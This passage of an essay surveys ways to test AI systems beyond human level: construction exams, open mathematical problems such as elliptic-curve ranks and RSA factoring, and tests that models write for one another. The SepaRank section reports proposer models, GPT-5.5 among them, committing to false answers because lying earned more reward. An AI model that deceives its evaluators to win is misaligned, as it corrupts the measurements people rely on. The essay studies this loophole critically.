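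The 64-digit code had also reached a ceiling. The proven bound is about 370 billion strings, but the exam's answer formats cannot express a code of this length with more than 531,441, so the highest possible score is 27.

### New ideas or more computing?

Once models master the present instances, the exam can continue only if larger instances also test something worth measuring. If larger instances only take longer to compute, the exam compares computing power.

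To find out how much computing alone helps, Zhang ran the baseline searches for 600 seconds instead of 10. This roughly doubled the results in the triangle problems, so models that scored 2 or 3 there, with two hours of computing, may have needed little more than a decent search program and time to run it. In eight other families, the extra time improved the baseline by less than 10%. For cap sets of length 10, the longer search raised the number of strings from 1,140 to 1,202. The simple idea of joining two smaller collections gives 2,240 at once, and the published record is 2,432.

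These results apply only to the search programs Zhang tried. A model can write a better one, and the time a good idea saves depends on the program it is compared with. But the results are reasonable evidence that performance on several of the families depends on using mathematical structure and not just on processor time.

Making an instance larger does not reliably make it harder, however. On cap sets, Astra averaged 0.88 at length 10 and 0.97 at length 12, because 12 is twice 6 and the best collection of length 6 is well known. The airline problem gives an even odder result:

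| Longest journey allowed | Best published network | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 flights | 104 | 0.84 |
| 5 flights | 364 | 0.53 |
| 6 flights | 745 | 0.98 |
| 7 flights | 1,320 | 0.15 |

With a limit of six flights, Astra built a network of about 730 airports, probably by recalling a famous symmetrical network with 728. With a limit of seven, it built a network of only 195. Any network that meets the six-flight limit also meets the seven-flight limit, so Astra could have submitted its previous answer again and scored about 0.55. It received each problem separately and apparently missed this option. Its low score therefore doesn't show that the seven-flight problem is harder.

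Some of the size experiments show a decline. In networks with at most three routes per airport, Astra's average fell from 0.95 at a limit of six flights to 0.66 at eight and 0.30 at ten. Each average comes from only two attempts.

The meaning of the reference also changes as problems grow. For cap sets of length 6, a score of 1 means a perfect answer. For length 12, it means matching the best answer found so far. At much greater lengths, which few mathematicians have studied, it might mean little more than applying the standard trick. A score of 1.2 could be a major discovery at one size and easy to get at another, so we can't compare scores across sizes without knowing how much effort went into each reference.

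Answer size sets another limit. The longest reference answer already takes 77,528 of the 128,000 tokens allowed, and the verifiers stop after 60 seconds. Models will have to submit much larger objects as short descriptions, such as the product of two cap sets, and only objects with a regular structure have such descriptions. If the best construction at some size is irregular, a model could find it but be unable to submit it.

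### Construction skill and general ability

Without tools, the models rank roughly in line with their general reputations, and within the Qwen3.5 family the overall score rises from 7.6 to 16.2 as the model gets larger. This is weak evidence that the exam measures general ability, because a wide range of models would rank similarly on almost any difficult test.

Narrow programs can also do very well on construction problems. AlphaTensor, a system from Google DeepMind, found new ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and can do little else. It could score well on that family of problems, just as Bostrom's imagined AI could solve IQ items without being useful for anything. Including fourteen families of problems makes such specialisation harder, but all of them reward finding an object that satisfies exact rules.

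Developers can also train models directly on such tasks, because the generators and verifiers are public. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that training on NP-complete puzzles improves reasoning in general, so this training could help on other tasks too. But a model trained on thousands of cap sets and networks would probably improve most on this exam.

Even within mathematics, constructions are a minority of the work. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) sorted the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 by type. Only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, which refute a general claim by producing an object that breaks it. Most of the others were general proofs. Showing a large cap set does not prove that no larger one exists, and the exam gives no credit for such a proof.

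A model that is good at constructing may not be good at proving. According to 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), the models tested on TCSExam, a set of 100 research problems in theoretical computer science, produced some new constructions but solved none of the open conjectures on their own. This suggests that a high score on the Endless Exam would be a poor predictor of which theorems a model can prove. It doesn't prove that constructing and proving are separate abilities, because the conjectures may simply have been harder.

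## Unsolved mathematical problems as test items

The conjectures in TCSExam have no answer key, because nobody had proved or refuted them when the models attempted them. A tester could build a whole test from *open problems* like these. Unlike ordinary exam questions, they go beyond what people have already worked out, and a model cannot have memorised the solutions. But the tester needs some way to recognise a correct answer that nobody has seen before.

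### Checking an answer that nobody had

The easiest answers to check are numbers, networks and other objects that a program can test by direct calculation, as in the Endless Exam. This works for only some problems, because a program cannot confirm a claim about all whole numbers by checking each one.

For general proofs, the tester can use a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is mechanical, so it works even on a proof that no mathematician understands. Someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem expresses the intended problem. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof for number 124 in a well-known list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But Erdős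 had left out a condition in some of his papers. Aristotle proved the version without that condition, which follows from a known result, and the harder version remained unsolved.

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, so other experts have to read them to check them. *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions that eleven mathematicians published in February 2026, depends on such experts. The mathematicians had already solved the questions in their own work but had not published the proofs, which they kept encrypted for about a week while AI developers attempted the questions. The questions therefore had human answers that no model could have seen.

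The proofs were hard to mark. OpenAI thought that six of its model's proofs were probably correct, then dropped one after outside mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind reported six correct proofs from its system Aletheia, but the experts it consulted disagreed about one of them. On a test of ten questions, one disputed proof changes the score by ten percentage points. Relying on expert readers also reintroduces a ceiling, because a proof that no expert can follow gets no credit unless someone translates it for a proof checker.

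### The rank of an elliptic curve

Some open problems have a series of increasingly high records, which looks more like a scale than a list of unrelated problems does. One such series concerns *elliptic curves*, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for a curve's *rational points*, the solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, x = 3 and y = 5 is a rational point on this curve, since 25 = 27 − 2.

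One rational point can lead to others. The straight line that touches the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at another rational point, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Drawing lines through known points and taking mirror images gives infinitely many more. On this curve, (3, 5) generates every rational point, so the curve has *rank* 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* mentions a well-established catalogue with hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5.

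Exhibiting 30 independent points on a curve proves that its rank is at least 30. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set this as a test item when the highest known rank was 29. The answer is a file containing the exact values of the curve's five coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 points. A program calculates each y and rejects the answer if any y is not rational. It must also confirm that no point can be built from the others. One standard method calculates a number for every pair of points, based on how fast their coordinates grow when the line construction is repeated. The points are independent exactly when the determinant of the resulting 30-by-30 table is not zero.

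The points give only a lower bound on the rank, because the curve might have another independent point that nobody has found. According to MathWorld, the 31 points on one record curve prove that its rank is at least 31, but the claim that it is exactly 31 depends on two unproved conjectures.

| Date | Rank at least | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
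| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| by 17 October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record within days, after mathematicians had searched for years. A team that included the two previous record holders then regained the lead. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, posted the team's curve of rank at least 32, the only one known at the time. By 19 November, three were known, including one from a group at the University of Sydney.

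All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies had introduced twenty years earlier, although Epoch AI had hoped that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve its item. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes how he sliced a complicated surface into infinitely many elliptic curves and searched for ones with many independent points. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), every slice already has 17 independent points, and the search behind the 2024 record found a slice with 12 more.

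After that, much of the work is searching through curves. Li, an amateur number theorist who works on microchips at Samsung, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 of them. He also found several other surfaces that yield high ranks, so the progress did not come from computing alone. But the records set since August are much better evidence that people and AI systems can search efficiently than that AI systems can invent a theory of ranks.

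The steps from one record rank to the next are also very unequal. Going from 28 to 29 took 18 years, and going from 30 to 31 took three days. Searchers have found thousands of curves with ranks of at least 30 or 31, so finding another one today is much less impressive than finding the first. Even an exact rank, such as 32, is therefore only a rough indication of the finder's ability.

Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. If 32 were the highest possible, every search for a higher rank would fail, and nobody could tell those failures from ones caused by a lack of ability. Blair Butler, one of the Sydney group, told Quanta Magazine that settling the question seems to require a new idea. His colleague Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had a secret method for reaching any rank. The records soon stopped, and he sees no hint of such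 a method.

### Factoring records

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to find the primes. The difficulty of such items has no natural upper limit, because anyone can multiply two larger primes. Every item is also certain to have an answer, which is not true of the elliptic curves.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that one division is enough to confirm his result. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). The previous record, RSA-250, was set in February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*).

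The new record lasted 16 days. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced that he had factored the number of that name with Claude on 19 September. The number is 896 bits long, which is 270 decimal digits. Weis printed it with its two factors, so one multiplication checks the claim. Readers can check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

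Both results used known methods. Lu ran the *general number field sieve*, the fastest known method for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer, using open-source software that he adapted for graphics processors (GPUs). *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) reports that the calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and that Cognition's AI agents helped to write and tune the code. For RSA-896, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software for GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis, an Anthropic researcher, had access to idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

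Unlike most open problems, these numbers have a difficulty that testers can estimate in advance. For a number N, the work of the sieve grows roughly like

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, RSA-260 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, expected it to need about three times as much. RSA-896 should also need about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The reported GPU time was 2.2 times as long, though the two teams may have used different processors.

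A factoring record therefore reflects both skill and computing power. Lu's skill shows in the main stage of the calculation, where he estimates he cut the computing power needed about tenfold compared with earlier public work. A less skilled team with ten times as many GPUs could have set the same record. To measure skill, a tester could give every system the same number to factor and the same hardware, then compare how long they took.

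Factoring a much larger RSA number would be more informative. By the formula, RSA-2048, whose size is common in encryption, needs about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. No budget could cover this, so anyone who factored it would almost certainly have a better algorithm or a powerful quantum computer. But for numbers between today's records and that size, success could come from either a better algorithm or a bigger budget.

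### How collections choose their problems

Most open problems do not belong to a series of increasing difficulty, so testers who want a larger test have to collect unrelated ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* takes problems from professional mathematicians who have tried to solve them, and a program checks each answer. Mathematicians also judge how notable a solution would be, and they rated the elliptic-curve item only "moderately interesting".

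Epoch AI now lists that item as solved by "human + AI", since Alpöge and Howell share the credit with Claude. This is fair to the people involved but makes the result harder to interpret as a test of the model, because the record does not show how far Claude would have got if they had not chosen the method or supplied the computing.

*HorizonMath* (2026) contains more than 100 problems, mostly unsolved, from eight areas of mathematics. Many require a construction better than the best published one. Others require an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can only calculate as a decimal, and a program checks whether the formula's value matches that decimal to many digits. A match is strong evidence for the formula but does not prove it. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, most leading models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently improved on the published results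 for two problems.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website with more than 1,100 Erdős problems, which were not designed as a test. Some are famous, and others have barely been noticed since Erdős mentioned them in a paper. The method of marking depends on the solution, which may be a construction that a program can check, a Lean proof, or an ordinary proof that Bloom and other mathematicians discuss on the site.

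In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these problems listed as open on the site. The model had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The literature search was useful, but it did not test whether the model could solve problems that people could not.

By January 2026, models were finding proofs of their own. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle turned the argument into a Lean proof. The problem's age was still misleading, because few people can have tried the version that the model solved. Erdős had worded the problem badly, and mathematicians had worked out what he probably meant only a few months earlier.

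### A famous problem used up

If a test-taker proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the success could not be explained by other researchers' neglect of the problem. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. If all the clues can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy, because the solver can try each possible value of one unknown and follow the links. Khot conjectured that if only nearly all the clues can be satisfied together, even telling the puzzle from one in which hardly any can be is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If he is right, then for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are NP-hard to find.

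On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of a conjecture, with a version for Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. Many experts had tried and failed to prove the conjecture, so this one success is strong evidence of the system's ability. Lean can check the proof, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or wait for experts to finish reading it.

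The conjecture, however, can no longer serve as a test item. A later model can find the proof online or learn it in training, and testers could not tell whether it would have found the proof alone. The item also distinguished the successful system only from those that had seriously attempted it, and developers rarely publish their failures. A company that solved five of 500 famous problems would have a longer list of successes than one that solved four of ten, despite a far lower success rate.

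### What a success or a failure is worth

Testers cannot calibrate an open problem as they would an exam question. In the Rasch model, an item that everyone fails has an infinite estimated difficulty, just as a perfect score gives an infinite estimated ability. The first success shows that one system could solve the problem, but gives little indication of how hard the problem was for that system.

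The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it depends on how many people were interested in it. Epoch AI tries to do better by asking the mathematicians who contribute problems how many people have made a serious attempt and how long a solution might take. Their answers are informed guesses, but the elliptic-curve item shows why it is risky to rely on them. It seemed that it might need a new idea, but a better search was enough to solve it.

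Failures are even harder to interpret. The system may have been too weak or have had too little time, or the problem may have no solution of the kind requested. Epoch AI warned that curves of rank 30 might not exist, though mathematicians generally thought this unlikely. A conjecture may also be false, in which case no system can prove it. An exam-setter who knows the answer can rule out both of these possibilities.

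Some of these difficulties matter less if testers give several systems the same new problems on the same day, with the same tools and computing power. The testers then don't need to know how hard the problems are, because the problems are equally unfamiliar to every system and an impossible one lowers every system's score by the same amount. *First Proof* came close to this by setting ten new questions with a common deadline, although the developers ran their own systems and chose their own procedures.

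A solved problem can be used again as a test item, as long as the systems being tested have not learned the solution. Epoch AI did this with a problem about *hypergraphs*, networks whose links can join more than two points. After two people had solved it with GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch gave it to other models, and several of them also solved it, which a list of first solvers would not have shown.

The comparison still needs far more problems than such tests usually have. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of solving each problem and another has a 4% chance, independently. On a batch of 50, the better system solves more problems only 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time, and solves fewer 18% of the time. By the significance rule used for neighbouring coding agents, the typical gap between the two would be significant only with about 560 problems. Bloom's website might supply that many, but a set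 of ten research questions could reveal only very large differences.

Testers could compare this year's systems with next year's by keeping an unchanged copy of an old model and also giving it the new batch of problems, without internet access. Its results would link the two batches, as shared models link the benchmarks in Epoch's index, provided it solved some of the new problems and failed others.

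## Tests written by the systems being tested

In 1535, the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia accepted a challenge from Antonio Maria Fior. Each man left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty, and Fior solved none. A contest like this does not need an examiner better at mathematics than the contestants, and its difficulty has no upper limit, because a stronger mathematician can always set harder problems. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing AI models in the same way.

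Exam writers now struggle to write questions that the models can't answer, and unsolved mathematical problems are scarce and of unknown difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open challenge the design of general tests that don't saturate at human level and need little or no human input. Models could supply such tests by writing questions for one another. But a competing model has an incentive to set an impossible question or insist that a wrong answer is right, so the test needs a way to settle disputes.

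### An answer stands until someone finds the error

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe four ways in which ordinary testing fails once models become more capable than the people testing them. The testers can no longer reliably write questions that are hard enough, and they cannot confirm an answer key, even if a model supplies one. They cannot judge a long answer as a whole. They also cannot say how difficult a question is, because they cannot tell a deep question from a vague or impossible one.

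People can often still check a single alleged error. Perhaps nobody can vouch for a fifty-page proof, but a mathematician who hears that a claim on page 31 fails for the number 6 can turn to that page and try 6. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a *witness*. In their test, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer counts as correct unless another model proves a specific error in it:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
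2. Every other model may attack the question or the answer. A single successful objection removes the question from the test.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain. The author of each question either accepts an answer or names an error in it.
4. The two models debate the alleged error, with up to five turns each, and the models not involved vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, people decide.

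The human judges rule only on a narrow claim about an answer and never have to certify the whole answer. An author may also object that an answer is too obscure to check, and the answerer loses if the judges agree. Without this rule, a model could win by writing something nobody could follow.

The results give each model two ratings, one for answering and one for writing questions:

chance that an answer stands = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − w − d)))

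Here a is the answerer's strength, w is the question-writer's strength, and d is how much harder the question is than the writer's others. This is the Rasch model with the difficulty split into two parts. Marro and colleagues considered a third rating for finding errors, but the results could not determine it. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because its author missed a mistake, and the outcome is the same either way. The rating for question-writing therefore covers both writing hard questions and finding errors.

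### Results for eight models

Marro and colleagues asked each of eight models to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all. This gave 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model, of which 1,897 passed the screening. The human judges, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, worked for about 90 hours. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, then marked the answers as a check. The last column gives scores on the AIME mathematics contest.

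| Model | Valid questions out of 44 | Answers correct according to GPT-5.4 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 15.7% | 5.8% |

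The ratings were stable. Ratings that Marro and colleagues calculated from four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win. Changing the instructions to the models barely changed their ranking.

The answering ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with three mathematics contests. The four strong models scored at least 82% on every contest, and the four weak ones scored below 28%. A test that put the strong four above the weak four but ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76, so the ratings were only a modest improvement on that. In the table, the four strong models also got nearly everything right, so even a test designed to avoid a ceiling was close to having one in its first trial.

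Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models, to imitate a future in which the judge is much weaker than the contestants. The ranking of answerers was exactly the same with GPT-3.5 as the final judge. But even a poor judge would have had trouble changing the ranking, because people had ruled on only 61 claims in the main run. Of these, 44 concerned answers and made up about 2% of the outcomes behind the ratings. The other 17 concerned whether a question should stay in the test.

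In a second check, GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's criticisms, although it judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers correct. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. They also report F1 scores, which should fall when a model misses errors, but all eight models' scores are almost exactly what they would be if no model had missed any. Since this is implausible for GPT-3.5, the check probably covered only the errors that models had alleged. It is good evidence that alleged errors are usually real, but it doesn't estimate how many errors models miss.

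### Errors that nobody finds

An answer that nobody has refuted may still be wrong. To estimate how often this happens, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. It found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models.

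Marro and colleagues expect fewer wrong answers to survive as models improve. The low rate among strong models only weakly supports this, because those models made few errors on these questions in the first place. Models with similar training may also make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer. It is still unknown how many errors survive on questions at the limit of the strongest models' ability.

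A stronger critic can later find errors that earlier critics missed. Marro and colleagues count this as an advantage, since testers can rerun the old questions with new critics instead of writing new questions. Finding errors later does not help a developer who has to decide now whether a model is safe to release.

The rule against obscure answers creates its own ceiling. If a correct proof is too advanced for the judges to check with reasonable effort, the answerer loses, just as it would for writing nonsense. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this for problems expressible in its formal language. People need to trust only the checking program, even when a formal proof is too long to read, so Marro and colleagues are wrong to object that people would have to trust the AI system that wrote it. They are right, however, that many tasks are hard to formalise and that a formal statement may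 not express the intended problem, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

### Duels that a program can referee

Two other tests largely avoid judges by allowing only questions whose answers a program can check. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), pairs of models take turns writing puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return `True`. The proposer must first supply a solution and loses the turn if it fails. If it works, the proposer wins if the opponent finds no solution, and the turn is a draw if the opponent finds one.

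Eighteen models played 918 duels, for about $2,350 in usage costs. Writing good puzzles was much harder than solving them. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of its opponents' valid puzzles but won only 38% of its turns as proposer. GPT-5.4 won 60% of its proposer turns, and no other model won more than 34%.

In MathDuels, 19 models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. A program compared the answers, and GPT-5.4, also a contestant, settled disagreements. This probably did little harm, because Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same decision about whether to keep a problem in 97.5% of the cases it reviewed.

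Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every solver. The two newest models wrote harder problems, about 28% of which went unsolved by at least one of the three previous leaders, compared with 8% of the problems from other models. This supports the claim that the test gets harder as stronger models join, though the evidence comes from only one group of new models.

MathDuels gives equal weight to solving problems and writing them, so Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall even though GPT-5.4 was the best solver. Tartaglia's contest counted only solved problems. Whether writing hard problems is part of mathematical ability depends on what the tester wants to measure.

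### Secret numbers and secret primes

A proposer can win a duel without being cleverer than the solver, for example by asking, "What number am I thinking of?" Requiring the proposer to write down the answer beforehand doesn't help, because the solver still has no way to work it out. Only a rule that the answer must follow from the question would exclude such puzzles.

Factoring problems like the RSA numbers get around that rule. The answer follows from the question, but a proposer who chose the primes has far less work to do than the solver. For example, in The Token Games, GPT-5.4 posed a disguised factoring problem whose answer was the prime 2^127 − 1, and Grok 4.20 failed to solve it.

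The best proposers often used puzzles of this kind. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and about half of GPT-5.4's involved *hashing*, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, secrets explain only part of GPT-5.4's success. When it was later given its own puzzles without its notes, it solved 332 of the 431 that its opponents had failed to solve. It may have had an advantage in guessing its own choices, but most of these puzzles were solvable without the secret.

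The same loophole affects a related proposal for recognising superintelligence. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* suggests having the AI write a test that human experts cannot answer. That condition alone is easy to meet, since a short program can produce thousands of factoring problems that no expert can solve.

### A reward for splitting the group

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces SepaRank, a test that tries to close the loophole by giving each question to several solvers and rewarding the proposer only if the solvers disagree. SepaRank also uses no judges. The proposer asks a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Each solver then reports the probability p that the committed answer is "yes".

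Solvers receive a penalty called the *Brier score*, the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A solver that reports 0.9 loses 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". If the solver believes that the chance of "yes" is q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so solvers do best by reporting what they believe.

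The proposer's reward is four times the variance of the reported probabilities, according to arxiviq, a newsletter that summarises research papers. These made-up examples show how it works with five solvers:

| Question | Reported probabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the answer | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| The answer is the proposer's secret | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
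| Some solvers know more than others | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Solvers are certain but disagree | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.96 |

A question about a secret number or secret primes scores no points if the solvers admit they don't know the answer. Weak models often don't admit this, so a worthless question can score points when they are the solvers. GPT-4o mini was confidently wrong 40% of the time, and its average penalty of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 0.5.

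In each round, SepaRank compares every model's rewards and penalties with the group average and combines them into one score. The test also chooses successful models as solvers more often as a game goes on, so that proposers have a reason to separate the strongest models and not just expose the weakest.

### Eleven models and a profitable lie

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds. In each round, every model wrote one question for five of the others to answer, which made 2,200 questions and 11,000 answers. They did this twice, once with short programs that return 0 or 1 and once with ordinary questions, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana). To save money, they ran the models with little or no reasoning.

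GPT-5.5 came first in the program version with a score of 12.9, followed by GPT-5.4 with 9.7 and Qwen3.7-Max with 3.3, arxiviq reports. GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, but only 0.70 with the AIME. With just eleven models, the true value of the first correlation could be from about 0.8 to 0.98.

Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than expected because it put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. These comments helped the solvers, who then tended to agree on the answer.

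Other proposers committed to answers that their programs did not return. This happened in 13% of cases, and these proposals earned 2.4 times as much as those with true answers. GPT-5.5, the winner, also made false commitments most often, 41% of the time according to arxiviq. SepaRank marks solvers against the committed answer, so when that answer is false, a solver that correctly works out what the program does can still receive a large penalty.

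Knowing what a program returns helps a solver very little against a proposer that lies 41% of the time. If the solver is certain of the true result but knows only the proposer's overall rate of lying, its best report puts 59% on that result, for an expected penalty of 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242. A solver that hasn't read the program gets 0.25 by reporting 50%. Against Claude Opus 4.8, which was honest 97.5% of the time, the same knowledge would cut the expected penalty to 0.024.

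A solver can do better by predicting when the proposer will lie. Han and colleagues expect understanding other agents to go along with general intelligence. That may be true, but it is a different skill from working out what a program does. In the program version, testers could remove the incentive to predict lies by marking solvers against the program's actual output. Ordinary questions have no such output, and some tested only whether solvers could guess the commitment, such as whether the reader's player name appears in a list.

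Copying is another problem, because all the models can see earlier questions. arxiviq reports that the share of repeated questions in the ordinary-language version rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

### The strongest model in the room

SepaRank has a more basic limit. If one model is far more capable than the others and asks a question that only it can answer, the others all report about 0.5, and the proposer gets no reward. The proposer also gets no reward if the others all agree on the same wrong answer. The solvers' reports look the same whether the proposer has a secret or is much more capable, so a rule that doesn't reward secrets also doesn't reward the hardest honest questions.

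The strongest model can therefore earn points as a proposer only with questions that some of the others can answer, and those questions mainly measure the others. Its lead has to show in its answers to their questions, where its penalty cannot fall below zero. The scoring also limits the lead, because no model in a group of eleven can be more than about three standard deviations above the average, so the maximum score in a game of 20 rounds is about 60. GPT-5.5 scored far below this, but even a vastly stronger model could not exceed it.

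Scores also depend on which models take part. If Han and colleagues replaced the weakest models with strong ones, GPT-5.5's score would fall even though GPT-5.5 hadn't changed. Keeping an old model in every test as a fixed point, as MathDuels does, makes the scores easier to compare.

Tests written by the systems being tested don't help find weaknesses that all the systems share. Go programs trained by self-play could not defend ring-shaped groups, and ordinary tournaments among them had not exposed this weakness. Similarly, models that write each other's exams may never ask about something none of them has learned to notice.

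### Agreement with older tests

All of these tests broadly agree with existing benchmarks, which is useful evidence that they measure something related to general ability. A test that ranked GPT-3.5 above GPT-5.2 would be useless. But existing benchmarks can confirm a ranking only where they still distinguish between models. Above their ceiling, a new test could begin to reward deception or cryptographic tricks and still agree with them just as closely.

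Both tests correlate well with ordinary benchmarks overall, but they rank GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders, so this agreement settles little about the best models. The Token Games put GPT-5.4 about 300 Elo points ahead, and the order of the top two stayed the same in 97% of random resamples. The program version of SepaRank put GPT-5.5 clearly ahead. The Token Games ran the models at their highest reasoning effort, while SepaRank used the lowest. GPT-5.5 scored higher on four of the five ordinary benchmarks that Henniger and Poesia used for comparison.

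A better check would use questions that people can answer but the models running the test cannot. Testers could have old, weak models write the questions and judge the answers of much stronger ones, then compare the resulting ranking with one from human experts. Marro and colleagues' experiment with weak judges is a first step, but strong models wrote many of its questions and settled most of its disputes. Testers could also check whether higher ratings predict later success at tasks a program can verify, such as proving new theorems in Lean. This would resemble the studies that followed children with high SAT scores into adulthood.

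### Fields with no objective check

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that for many tasks nobody would notice when AI became much better than the best people. He imagines a tester in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s the grandmasters would have marked some of the program's best moves as mistakes. Chess avoids this problem because testers can compare programs by having them play each other.

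Medicine has no such contest. If an AI system detects a cancer that no radiologist can see, a test based on radiologists' opinions counts a false alarm, so the system's better detection lowers its score. Someone could find the error by checking a year later which patients had developed cancer, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment recommendations are even harder to test, because if the system recommends an effective drug that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to give it and nobody will learn that it works.

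Even a measurable outcome may not show how far a system exceeds human ability. Driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they have to obey the speed limit, so the accident figures don't show whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

Manheim's argument is weaker where outcomes can eventually be observed. Hospitals run trials that assign treatments at random and count who recovers, and these can show that a treatment works before anyone understands why. A trial could compare an AI system's recommendations with doctors' in the same way, at least for treatments that an ethics board would approve. Testing would be slow and expensive, but doctors' judgement would not limit the level of ability it could measure.

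His argument is strongest for questions that no later event settles, such as whether a philosophical argument is good or a law is fair. Marro and colleagues do not claim that their method works there, because a bad moral judgement may contain no specific error that a judge can confirm. SepaRank would still produce a ranking, since it needs only a committed answer. But if all the other models had committed to the same mistake, a model with better moral judgement would lose points for giving its own view.
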